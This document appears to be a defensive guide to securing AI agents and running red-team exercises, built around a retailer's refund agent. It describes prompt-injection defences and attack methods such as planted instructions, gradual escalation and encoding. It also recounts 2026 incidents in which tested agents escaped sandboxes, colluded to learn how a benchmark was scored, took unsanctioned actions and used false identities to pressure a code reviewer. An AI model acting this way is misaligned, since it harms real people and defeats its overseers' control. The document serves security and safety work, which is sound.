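CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, is the best-known version of code-then-execute. It suits requests from someone the organisation trusts. Suppose a supervisor at the retailer types, "Send the warehouse manager a summary of this week's complaints about broken mugs." CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. A privileged model reads the request and writes a short program: fetch the complaints, summarise them, and email the summary to the warehouse manager.
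2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the emails.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, writes the summary.
4. The interpreter labels the summary with where its contents came from and who may read them.
5. Before sending it, the interpreter checks those labels against a security policy.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the program and the labels protect against different attacks. Because the privileged model never sees the complaints, a malicious complaint can't add a second recipient, a property called control-flow integrity. The complaint could still make the summary include a customer's home address, and only the labels and the policy can stop that address from going to someone who shouldn't have it.

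The guarantee assumes that the original request is trustworthy and that the policies are complete. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that supply false data instead of instructions. They succeeded 49.1% of the time against an agent that relied only on its model's own resistance, and 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with ordinary policies. A strict version, which also tracked indirect influences between pieces of data, reduced this to zero. The paper warns that complete policies are much harder to write in real settings than in a test.

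CaMeL also makes agents less useful, because the privileged model has to write its program before it has seen any of the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss with five models on 112 multi-agent professional tasks. CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The loss was generally smaller with stronger planners, so it may be smaller with newer models. The researchers also had to document the format of every tool's output, because the planner couldn't look at an example first. A template could include this documentation so that product teams don't each have to write it.

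A product manager could reasonably question whether CaMeL's protection is worth so much lost work, because GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it in another of the paper's tests. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the attacks may have been too weak, and cite other research in which attackers who adapted their methods beat every leading model tested. CaMeL limits the agent's steps whether or not the model detects an attack, which matters more for an agent that can move money than for one that drafts meeting notes.

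The 2026 successors to CaMeL address several of its weaknesses. *CapLite* (2026) reduces token use for small models and does not rely on the model to write any security rules. It used 17,100 tokens per task, compared with 93,700 for CaMeL and 28,000 for an undefended agent. None of the attacks on CapLite succeeded, while 20 of 13,935 succeeded against CaMeL. But CapLite completed only about 29% of tasks while under attack, roughly the same as CaMeL. Three less restrictive defences completed 35% to 41% but let through 214 to 676 attacks.

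CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check of the whole program before it runs. CaMeL's own policies examine one tool call at a time, so they can't easily enforce a rule such as "every complaint the agent opens must eventually be resolved or passed to a person". CaMeLoT converts the program into a simplified map of its possible paths and searches for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planner, which tries again. This avoids running a plan that would fail at the last step, but because the map is simplified, CaMeLoT can also reject some safe plans.

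When a company deploys several agents, protecting each one separately may not make them safe together. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent obtained job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. All three were protected by CaMeL. An attacker's instruction in the database passed through the database agent and the coordinator as harmless data. The coordinator then pasted it into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the details to the attacker.

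The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. In their tests, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and zero with multi-CaMeL. The extra protection reduced usefulness on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points. IMDA suggests a similar but simpler approach, in which agents send each other structured requests instead of free text. A template is a good place to enforce such rules, because when two product teams' agents communicate, neither team controls both agents.

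### Meta's Rule of Two

A team can apply Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) before choosing any of these architectures. It concerns three properties:

- **A:** the agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" says an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change data or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three, it should not work autonomously, and a person or "another reliable means of validation" has to check what it does. The rule resembles Simon Willison's warning about data theft, but it also covers agents that can do damage without sending anything, for example by deleting records.

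The refund agent has all three properties. The retailer can't remove A, because customers are strangers. Removing B would leave the agent unable to look up orders or reach the payments system. The retailer could restrict C by having a supervisor approve every refund and reply, but approval fatigue would soon set in. That leaves another form of validation. The baseline's payment check is a good candidate for refunds, but it doesn't check what the agent writes to customers.

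The rule works by removing at least one of the three properties that an attack needs. An attacker who takes control of an agent has nothing to steal if the agent has no private data, and can't do much with what the agent reads if it has no way to act. This protection can be lost later if somebody connects a tool that adds the missing property. Meta suggests that tools could declare which properties they involve. The template's gateway could then refuse any tool that would give the agent all three.

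Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent ordinary mistakes, excessive permissions or misinformation in an agent's answers, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. It published no measurements of how much the rule reduces an agent's usefulness. For the refund agent, following the rule would take up a supervisor's time or require the team to build a reliable check.

### The refund agent as an action-selector

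CaMeL is a poor fit for the refund agent's main job. Its guarantee depends on a trusted request, but every refund request comes from a stranger, so an attacker could dictate the program that the privileged model writes. The retailer knows in advance what should happen to a refund request, so it doesn't need a model to plan the steps. The action-selector pattern, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest for a furniture shop's customer-service chatbot, is simpler and safer.

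In this version, the model reads an email and returns an order number and one action from a short list, such as "refund", "ask for a photograph", "send the returns policy" or "pass to a supervisor". The model has no tools. Ordinary software confirms that the order belongs to the verified sender, checks the delivery date and the limits, pays the refund and sends a reply that a person wrote in advance. The model never sees the order record, so an attacker can't manipulate the model through a gift message in that record either.

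This is what happens to the six threats in the agent's threat model:

| Threat | Effect of the pattern | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of customer data | Removed from this route, because the model sees no records and writes no replies | Anyone who has taken over a customer's email account can still pose as that customer |
| Refund that breaks the policy | An email can get "refund" selected, but can't bypass the software's checks | Lies that the software can't check, such as "the mug arrived broken" |
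| Poisoned note | Removed, because the model neither reads nor writes notes | Nothing on this route, but the agent no longer remembers past complaints |
| Double payment | None | The payments system still has to reject repeated refund references |
| Malicious tool | The model can't choose a tool | An engineer can still connect a bad one to the surrounding software |
| Overloaded supervisors | None | An attacker can send thousands of emails that lead to "pass to a supervisor" |

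The pattern removes two threats and weakens two others, mostly by taking away things the agent used to do. Customers would receive standard replies, and an email that raised two problems might fit none of the actions. If 15% of the day's 2,000 emails went to staff for this reason, and each took three minutes, the retailer would need 15 extra hours of staff time a day. Before adopting the pattern, the retailer can measure the real percentage by running the selector on last month's emails without letting it act.

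If the retailer finds the standard replies too cold, it could add context-minimisation, in which a second model writes the reply from the chosen action and the result, without seeing the customer's email. The reply would be friendlier, and the email could not directly influence its wording. But the second model would need a strictly limited version of the result, because a full order record would reintroduce the gift message.

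### How GovTech built a governed route to tools

IMDA's case study describes how Singapore's GovTech decided in phases how much freedom to give coding agents while the controls for them were still under development. In October 2025, after testing for threats such as manipulated agents and compromised MCP servers, GovTech introduced the coding assistants Windsurf and GitHub Copilot in agent mode. It added Claude Code in April 2026.

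The first phase had three limits. Only GovTech's own employees could use the assistants, since they were a smaller group that the agency could train. These employees could use them only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and had lower levels of data access. The assistants could plan and write code in the developer's own environment, but they could not connect to any MCP servers to use outside tools.

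During this phase, GovTech prepared for wider use by setting up central logging and monitoring. It also tried out the first version of its MCP Governance Framework, which serves as a template, though it isn't called one. Developers ran their agents inside a container, an isolated software environment, and could connect only to approved MCP servers. GovTech then used red teaming to check that these controls worked against external threats.

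The framework was secure in design but awkward to use. It required complicated containers on each developer's machine and infrastructure that GovTech had to host itself. To reduce what the case study calls "adoption friction", GovTech dropped both requirements. The revised version uses the coding tools' built-in sandboxes and an MCP gateway hosted by Cloudflare, where these are available.

The second phase was just beginning when IMDA published the case in mid-2026. GovTech planned to extend the assistants to developers in other government agencies, then to outside vendors and contractors. Its own developers would get the revised MCP route first, starting with the server for the design tool Figma. Servers for other tools, such as the code-hosting service GitLab, would follow depending on demand and risk.

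Simplifying the framework probably made it safer in one respect, because developers have less reason to avoid controls that don't slow them down. It also made security depend less on GovTech's own containers and more on Cloudflare and the makers of the coding tools. The original red-team exercise tested a different architecture, so its results may not apply to the new one. The case study doesn't give those results or mention a second exercise. It is good evidence that a large organisation can introduce agents in stages and revise a template that people dislike, but it doesn't show how many attacks either version would stop.

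### The argument for templates

The case for spending security specialists' time on templates, instead of on reviewing agents one at a time, has three premises:

1. Most product teams lack security expertise.
2. Teams keep the defaults they receive.
3. One fix to a template reaches every agent built on it.

*Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* says that product teams often lack the knowledge for threat modelling and secure design, and that security experts have too little time to advise them all. At Google, a small team maintains the secure components that many thousands of web developers use. But a template can't replace all of a product team's judgement. Even in an otherwise sound architecture, an engineer who doesn't realise that customers can write gift messages may feed whole order records to the model. The team still needs a threat model for whatever is particular to its agent.

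Whether teams keep secure defaults depends on how easy it is to abandon them. Google's developers keep theirs partly because unsafe code doesn't compile, but the company also made the safe option pleasant to use. *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, which describes how Google reduced XSS over two years, mentions consulting support for developers as well as automatic checks. Google also automates reviews of products built on its secure frameworks, which speeds up launches. On Android, Vander Stoep found that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that engineers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size.

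Templates for agents don't yet have this advantage. If a team adopted CaMeL, its agent could fail at more tasks and use over three times as many tokens, and the team would be tempted to temporarily connect a tool directly. The retailer can make this harder by keeping the payments key in the gateway, so that an agent outside the template can't pay anyone. It should also treat frequent requests for exceptions as a sign that the template needs work, as GovTech did with its containers.

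One fix reaches every agent only if the agents share a running component, such as the gateway. If each product team copies the template's code into its own project, correcting the original doesn't change the copies. Prompts, settings and copied code are harder to update, and the security team needs a record of which version each agent uses.

Older agents can miss the protections in newer templates, a problem Google has had with its web services. Google's *A recipe for scaling security* describes how the company introduced a browser rule, from about 2016, that limits which scripts a web page can run. Engineers first worked directly with the teams behind critical services, then changed the defaults so that newly launched services had the rule automatically. The new defaults did not by themselves protect existing services. Some old components at Google also remain exempt from its cross-site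 scripting (XSS) protections and account for part of the remaining XSS risk. Templates for agents will probably age faster than web frameworks, because models, tools and attacks change quickly.

A flaw in a shared component can also affect every agent that uses it. Suppose the retailer has 20 agents that make payments. If each team builds its own payment check, with a 10% chance of a serious mistake, about two agents will have one. If all 20 use a single check built by specialists, with a 2% chance of a mistake, the expected number falls to 0.4. But there is now a 2% chance that all 20 fail in the same way, and an attacker who discovers the flaw in one agent can use it on the rest. With a £10,000 daily cap on each agent, the retailer could lose £200,000 in a day. The template is still the better choice on average, but the retailer should also cap the daily total for all agents at less than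 £200,000, in a system that doesn't rely on the template's code.

Computer-use agents are the clearest example of agents that don't fit any template, because they normally look at the screen before deciding on each step, while CaMeL requires the whole plan in advance. To meet this requirement, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write branches for many possible situations, such as whether a cookie notice appears. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five in CaMeL's earlier tests with simple tools. The best agents kept up to 57% of their normal performance. Attackers could still influence which branch an agent took, for example with a fake cookie notice that led to a malicious website.

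Agents that type commands directly into a computer are also hard to secure. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's central idea and another system, Progent, for such agents. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which this was measured. The paper limits this conclusion to its own simplified versions, so the full systems might do better. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's plans use a form of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove what a program will do. It recommends a more restricted language designed for security.

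Forcing an unusual agent into an unsuitable template would burden its owner without providing the usual protection. The retailer would do better to use the hours that templates save on ordinary agents to give the unusual one its own threat model and specialist review. If the reviewers can't find a way to limit what the agent can do, it should work only in a sandbox, with no customer data and no payments key.

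## How a red-team exercise on an agent is run

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to make a system fail in ways that matter. At the retailer, testers would play a stranger who wants someone else's address or an undeserved refund. The refund agent's threat model includes a test for each of its six threats. The red team runs those tests, then looks for attack routes that the threat model doesn't list.

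### Penetration tests, benchmarks, capability evaluations and bug bounties

Companies often use the term "red teaming" for other kinds of test, which answer different questions.

| Test | Question | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Can testers break into these systems through technical flaws? | Try to reach the payments server from the internet |
| Benchmark | How does a model score on a fixed set of tasks? | Compare two suppliers' models on the same published attacks |
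| Capability evaluation | What can a model do at its best? | Usually left to the supplier, which might test whether the model can write working attack code |
| Bug bounty | What can outsiders find if they are paid for it? | Reward anyone who reports a way to see a stranger's order |
| Red-team exercise | Can an adversary achieve this particular goal? | Get a stranger's address out of the agent by any permitted route |

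The Cloud Security Alliance describes penetration testing as simulating attacks to find and exploit vulnerabilities. It describes red teaming as simulating a complex, multi-stage attack by a determined adversary, often to test whether the organisation notices and responds, according to THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Issues Recommendations on Using AI for 'Offensive Security'* (2024). A penetration tester who breaks into an unpatched server has succeeded. If a red team's goal were to obtain a customer's address, it would use the server only if that led to the address, and would ignore it if asking politely by email were faster.

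Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on their work on Microsoft's AI red team in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. They argue that benchmarks make models easy to compare but measure only the harms their makers had in mind. They consider red teaming much more laborious, but better at finding new kinds of harm and risks specific to one application. Abuse of the retailer's refund policy, for example, is a risk that no public benchmark covers.

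A model's success in a capability evaluation sets a lower bound on its abilities, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). Evaluators sometimes switch off a model's safeguards to see its full ability. A red team testing the refund agent leaves the safeguards on to find out whether they work.

A bug bounty runs on the live service for as long as the company pays for it, and can attract very good testers, such as one researcher who earned over $50,000 for finding flaws in customer-service chatbots. But outsiders choose what to test, so perhaps none of them will think to check the agent's notes.

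### Security testing and harmful-content testing

"AI red teaming" can mean two jobs. Security testers look for ways to steal data, misuse tools or take over accounts, while other testers look for harmful content, such as hate speech or dangerous advice to someone in distress. Microsoft's team, which does both, began with security in 2018 and took on more harmful-content work as chatbots spread. By October 2024 it had completed over 80 operations on more than 100 products.

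Bullwinkel and colleagues find security flaws easier to judge than harmful content, which is more subjective, because testers can usually reproduce and explain the flaws. To check an image generator for gender bias, the team wrote prompts that didn't specify anyone's gender, sent each one 50 times, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. The team also tests what happens to ordinary users. They consider harmful content probably worse when a model produces it for someone who asked innocently than when it produces the same content for someone who worked hard to get it.

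The refund agent mostly needs security testing, but the retailer may also want to test how it answers a customer who mentions a bereavement. If the retailer hires an outside firm, the contract should specify which kind of testing the firm will do. Polite replies to 10,000 offensive messages would not show whether the agent pays the wrong refunds.

### The objective and the rules of engagement

Suppose the retailer has added the controls from the threat model but kept the agent's original design, in which the model looks up orders, keeps notes and writes its own replies. Claims above £100 go to a supervisor. Before deploying this version, the retailer commissions a two-week red-team exercise.

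Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm an attack could do and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it, because this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from a favourite technique. The objective might be to obtain another customer's personal data, or a refund that the policy forbids, starting with only an email account.

The rules of engagement are a written agreement about what testers may do. For the refund agent they might include these:

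- Testers may attack a test copy of the agent by email and by placing test orders.
- They may not attack the model's supplier, the payments company or any real customer, or send messages outside the test mail system.
- If a real customer's record appears, they stop, leave it uncopied and call a named contact.
- Either the lead tester or the head of customer support can end the exercise at any time.
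- Findings stay in one restricted folder, since they amount to instructions for robbing the shop.

The retailer should also check the supplier's terms, which may restrict attacks on the model even through the retailer's own software.

### Scenarios from the threat model

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) provides requirements, steps and example prompts for testing agents. It has 12 threat categories, according to the online summary *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, and leaves threat modelling to MAESTRO, a separate Alliance method. The retailer can skip the category on physical machinery and most of the one on groups of agents.

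Two of the guide's categories would add to the retailer's threat model. "Checker-out-of-the-loop" covers what an agent does when the person who should check its work is unavailable. The retailer's six threats include tired supervisors but not absent ones. "Untraceability" covers whether anyone can reconstruct what the agent did.

Microsoft's team describes each attack by the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. The actor can be someone with no bad intentions. In a shortened form, the retailer's scenarios could look like this:

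| Scenario | Actor | Route | Harm if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's data | Someone with an email account | Instructions in an email, or in the gift message of a test order | A reply contains another customer's address |
| False approval | A customer with a real order | Claims over several emails that a manager agreed | A refund breaks the policy |
| Planted note | The same customer | Gets a false note recorded and returns days later | The agent relies on the note |
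| Absent supervisor | A customer with a £240 claim | Writes when nobody is on duty | The agent pays without approval |
| Missing trail | Any successful attacker | Any of the routes above | Staff cannot find the email that caused the loss |
| Honest confusion | An ordinary customer | Asks about two orders and a lost parcel | The wrong refund, or someone else's details |

### A realistic copy with invented customers

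IMDA recommends a test environment that mirrors the live one as closely as possible, but advises organisations to weigh realism against the danger of too early giving an agent tools that affect the real world. The retailer's test copy should therefore use the same model version, instructions, tools and limits as the live agent, with a dummy payments system and a mail server that delivers only to test mailboxes. If engineers gave the copy broader database access for convenience, the exercise would find leaks that the live agent doesn't have, while narrower access could hide leaks that it does have.

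The order database holds 500 invented customers. Each has an address that exists nowhere else, so a text search of outgoing mail reveals any leak. The testers get several accounts, including an attacker, a victim, an honest customer and a supervisor. Before each session, engineers restore the database and notes to a clean state. Otherwise, a note planted on Monday could cause a strange refund on Thursday that testers mistake for a result of Thursday's attack.

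### Manual and automated attempts

People usually go first, because they can notice something odd and follow it up. At the retailer, a tester might ask ordinary questions for three emails, learn how the agent describes its rules, and use that wording in the fourth. Testing single messages would miss such an approach. The main types of attack are:

- asking outright for something forbidden;
- claiming authority, such as a manager's approval;
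- hiding instructions in content that the agent will read later;
- moving towards the forbidden request over several messages;
- disguising a request through translation, unusual formatting or encoding;
- flooding the agent or its supervisors;
- combining several small weaknesses.

Microsoft's testers found that simple handwritten attacks often work at least as well as mathematically optimised ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend attacking the whole system, not just the model. In one operation, testers got a system to reveal its internal functions, used planted instructions to produce a script that ran those functions, and extracted private user data. In another, an outdated video-processing component let a malicious file reach internal resources without the testers having to trick the model. The retailer's testers should likewise attack the program that opens customers' photographs.

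The model's abilities affect which attacks are worth trying. For example, encoded attacks waste the testers' time if a small model can't decode the text, but a larger model may decode it and follow the instructions.

Testers then automate the repetitive work. PyRIT, Microsoft's free red-teaming tool, can produce variations on an attack, run multi-turn conversations and score the answers. Microsoft has since released an AI Red Teaming Agent that runs automated scans and reports attack success rates. Ready-made tests are also available. For example, the online summary of the Alliance's guide lists AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases for prompt injection.

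Red teams need to repeat each attack because it can fail on one try and succeed on the next. If an attack works 5% of the time and attempts are independent, a single try has a 95% chance of missing it. Making 60 tries reduces that chance to about 5% (0.95^60).

Automated scoring works for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech. Bullwinkel and colleagues found it less reliable in specialised fields like medicine and cybersecurity, where they needed experts. For the refund agent, the expert is someone who knows the returns policy well enough to recognise a refund that looks generous but is correct.

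### Success means an action

The team has to define a successful attack before the first attempt. For an agent, the definition should depend on what happened in the connected systems, because the agent's messages may not match its actions. If the agent writes "I have refunded you £90" but the payments log is empty, no money has been stolen, though the false promise is a separate fault. If the agent sends the payment and then refuses the request, the attack has succeeded.

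IMDA suggests evaluating different parts of an agent's work in different ways. Ordinary software can check structured tool calls, while people or another model assess free text. The retailer can therefore detect a forbidden refund from the payments log and a leaked address with a text search, and needs human judgement only for misleading replies.

It also helps to record how far each attack got. Suppose an email causes the model to request a stranger's order, but the lookup tool blocks the request. No harm results, so this doesn't count towards the attack success rate. But only one control stopped the attack, and the team should know that before anyone proposes loosening the tool's permissions.

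The exercise can also test the staff. The summary of the Alliance's guide suggests measuring response times, time to containment and the number of malicious actions that nobody detected. The retailer could send the test system's alerts to the real duty supervisor without warning them beforehand.

### From findings to regression tests

Suppose the team sends 1,200 emails, 200 by hand and 1,000 with a program, and 31 of them cause a harm that counts as a success. The overall success rate is about 2.6%, but it depends heavily on which attacks the team chose. In triage, the team reproduces the 31 cases, groups those with the same cause, finds that they come from three flaws, and decides what to fix first.

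| Flaw | Repair | Regression test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tells a customer where the courier left a parcel, including the neighbour's name and address | The lookup tool omits the courier's note | Put a unique address in the note and search every reply for it |
| A customer claims £80 three times on a £240 order, staying below the limit each time | The payments system applies the £100 limit to the order's total refunds | Send three claims on one order and confirm that the second goes to a supervisor |
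| The agent promises a refund that the payment check has refused | Ordinary software writes the sentence about the refund's status | Make the check refuse and compare the reply with the payments log |

The disclosure of the neighbour's address comes first because the retailer can't undo it. It is also an awkward case for the threat model because the lookup tool worked as designed and returned only the sender's own order. Nobody had considered that an order record might contain somebody else's details. Either an honest or a malicious customer could trigger this flaw.

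The Alliance's method has four phases (preparation, execution, analysis and reporting), and the reporting phase includes suggested fixes for what the testers found. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and product teams develop the fixes. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated break-fix cycles, in which testers attack again after each repair. They also suggest that attackers and defenders work together continuously, because a repair can create a new problem.

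Retesting should include variations on the original attack, because a fix can block that attack without closing the flaw. Suppose the engineers fix the split refunds by adding up each order's refunds for the day. The original three emails now fail, but a tester who sends the second one after midnight still gets another £80.

Each confirmed flaw then becomes a regression test, which automatically checks whether the flaw has returned. Tests of fixed rules need only one run per change, but tests that depend on the model need many runs with reworded emails. The secure-by-design template is a good place to keep these tests, because other agents that read order records may quote the same courier's notes.

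### Knovel's test of data boundaries

City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, has an internal agent system that retrieves business figures and company knowledge for its staff. The company considered data leakage a key risk. In a case that IMDA describes, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested whether employees could obtain information they were not authorised to access.

Knovel used seven user accounts and four data domains (property, financial, commercial and hospitality), which gives 28 combinations. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and held conversations that moved gradually towards forbidden subjects. For example, a user with access only to property data might end up asking about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue.

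The testers compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. This is a good precaution because a language model can invent a plausible revenue figure, which is a problem but not a leak, and a tester can't easily tell the difference without the authorised answer.

Knovel's testers also gave the system partly correct versions of its own hidden instructions and tool calls to see whether it would correct the mistakes or fill in what was missing. A system that refuses to reveal this information when asked directly can still help someone who appears to know most of it already.

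IMDA's summary doesn't give the number of leaks Knovel found, so the case is useful as an example of method, but it isn't evidence that such systems are safe. The grid shows which boundaries the testers checked but not how thoroughly, since a single shallow conversation could fill a cell. The testers acted as logged-in employees for this risk, so the retailer would need separate tests for instructions planted by outsiders.

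The retailer could make a smaller grid with three accounts (two customers and a supervisor) and four kinds of record (orders, addresses, complaint notes and internal refund guidance). Checking all 12 combinations by hand would take an afternoon, and a program could repeat the checks whenever someone changed the agent.

### Google and Singapore's tests of computer-use agents

Google and three Singapore government bodies (the Cyber Security Agency, GovTech and IMDA) tested computer-use agents in three possible public-sector jobs: checking government websites for faults, testing the safety of other organisations' chatbots, and helping citizens apply for social assistance.

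For the chatbot job, the testers collected real attempts to defeat chatbots' safeguards, in different lengths, languages and formats. The agent handled the languages and formats well but had trouble copying long responses accurately, because it worked from screenshots. Such errors matter in automated red teaming, because a program that misreads responses may report a failed attack as a success or miss a successful one.

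The agent worked with real chatbots, some of them in staging environments for safety. The testers could therefore see how it handled usage limits, slow pages and other errors that a simplified mock-up might have lacked.

An agent that tests chatbots has to read their replies. The testers' malicious chatbot, described under network limits, could use its replies to send the testing agent to arbitrary web addresses. The retailer's attack program would face the same danger if it read replies from an agent that another attacker had already compromised.

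In the social-assistance job, testers gave the agent more personal information than an application needed and checked whether it left out the surplus. In a significant number of cases, the agent included it. Its written reasoning at each step suggested that it sometimes considered the extra details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include everything it received. IMDA notes that such findings allow more specific instructions. A firmer remedy, where the form allows it, would be to give the agent only the information the form asks for.

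The testers kept a person involved throughout because agents with such broad powers can behave in ways the test's designers don't expect.

### How an exercise can cause harm

The simplest accidents happen when a test is connected to live systems or real data. If an engineer copies the live configuration and forgets to replace the payments key, the agent could pay out thousands of pounds in response to 1,000 automated emails before the daily cap stops it. A test database made from real customer records could expose customers' details to the testers, and the written findings might then include their addresses.

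A test on the live service can also use up the daily cap, shutting out legitimate customers, and leave false notes in the agent's memory. The work can harm the testers as well. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that red teamers may see a great deal of disturbing material, and recommend that they be able to step away and get mental-health support.

An attack agent adds a further danger because, unlike a script with a fixed list of emails, it chooses its own steps and may choose one outside the rules of engagement. In 2026, agents under test took such steps at several of the most experienced organisations in the field.

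### The 2026 testing incidents

The July attack on Hugging Face, over which California is suing OpenAI, began during a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. OpenAI was running it in an isolated research environment and had deliberately reduced some safeguards. Once the models reached the internet, they identified Hugging Face as a likely source of information about the benchmark (recounted in part in Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization*). METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated the agents' behaviour in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack. Their activity seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored.

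OpenAI's set-up therefore failed to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes sandboxes for models during research, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The false test instructions made this behaviour more likely, and no technical barrier made up for the mistake.

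*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports similar events at Google and Meta. Many researchers at the AI companies think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of such escapes over the summer. This is a guess, and it is hard to make a better estimate where monitoring was inadequate.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of failure. It had deliberately given its agents open internet access, and they never broke out of their sandbox. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

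In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure the code's reviewer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledges that the outcome in several cases depended on people's vigilance. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped everything within about an hour.

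The rate of about 8% (10 of 122 runs) is a poor estimate of how often agents misbehave. The actions were connected, because some agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters, and it says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had made three promised changes by 1 October, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluations. The changes cover internet access, monitoring and test design, and the incident report explains the reasons for them.

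| What went wrong | What AISI decided to do |
|---|---|
| Agents had open internet access so that they could download tools | Require a positive reason for internet access, and control it in detail |
| General security monitoring caught the activity only afterwards | Watch each evaluation as it runs, with the ability to flag or block actions |
| Some instructions wrongly suggested that no permitted solution existed | Check that the intended route can solve the task |
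| Staff had not revisited an old judgement that open access was an acceptable risk | Assume that a capable model may exceed its task, and limit the possible harm in advance |

Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because AISI had not thought models trained to behave well would need the instruction. It might have helped, but later experiments cast doubt on whether it would have been enough. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

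A red team therefore can't rely on an agent to notice where the exercise ends. AISI (2026) concluded in October that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. In August, Ollie Whitehouse, the National Cyber Security Centre's chief technology officer, had responded to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents by calling for strong safeguards and real-time oversight (UKTN, *NCSC concerned over 'unsanctioned actions' of frontier AI models*, 2026).

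### Official advice on safe test environments

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded in October with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which contains ten voluntary practices in five stages. The table also shows what a retailer could take from each stage.

| Stage | Key practices | For the refund agent's exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | Use dummy payments and test mailboxes, and rehearse the shutdown |
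| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Watch outgoing traffic, after checking that a harmless forbidden message sets off the alarm |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Keep logs where neither agent can alter them, and cancel the test keys |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Find and close the gap before the next run |
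| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly | Tell anyone affected and check whether data-protection law requires a notice |

For technical controls, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use test environments, clear instructions about the limits of the task, and network access through a monitored gateway. They advise organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes. Both people and AI systems should red-team the controls before use, but AI systems should do so only where actions outside the agreed scope couldn't harm critical systems.

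Monitoring by other AI systems has limits. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that the leading companies rely almost entirely on AI to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson reports that security experts favour combining human oversight, technical controls and AI. The guidance also encourages outside audits and more involvement by executives in decisions to restart.

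The Australian guide *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, recommends threat-modelling the test itself, including how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. Its other key actions are limiting permissions and using short-lived credentials, testing emergency shutdown procedures, and fixing vulnerabilities and learning from past incidents. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

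Both documents mainly address tests of highly capable agents. The US practices are for organisations that train or evaluate such agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies say deployers of these agents may also find them useful. The Australian guide focuses on tests of hacking and cyber defence abilities in which agents can run code, use networks or operate with reduced safeguards. It does not cover live production systems.

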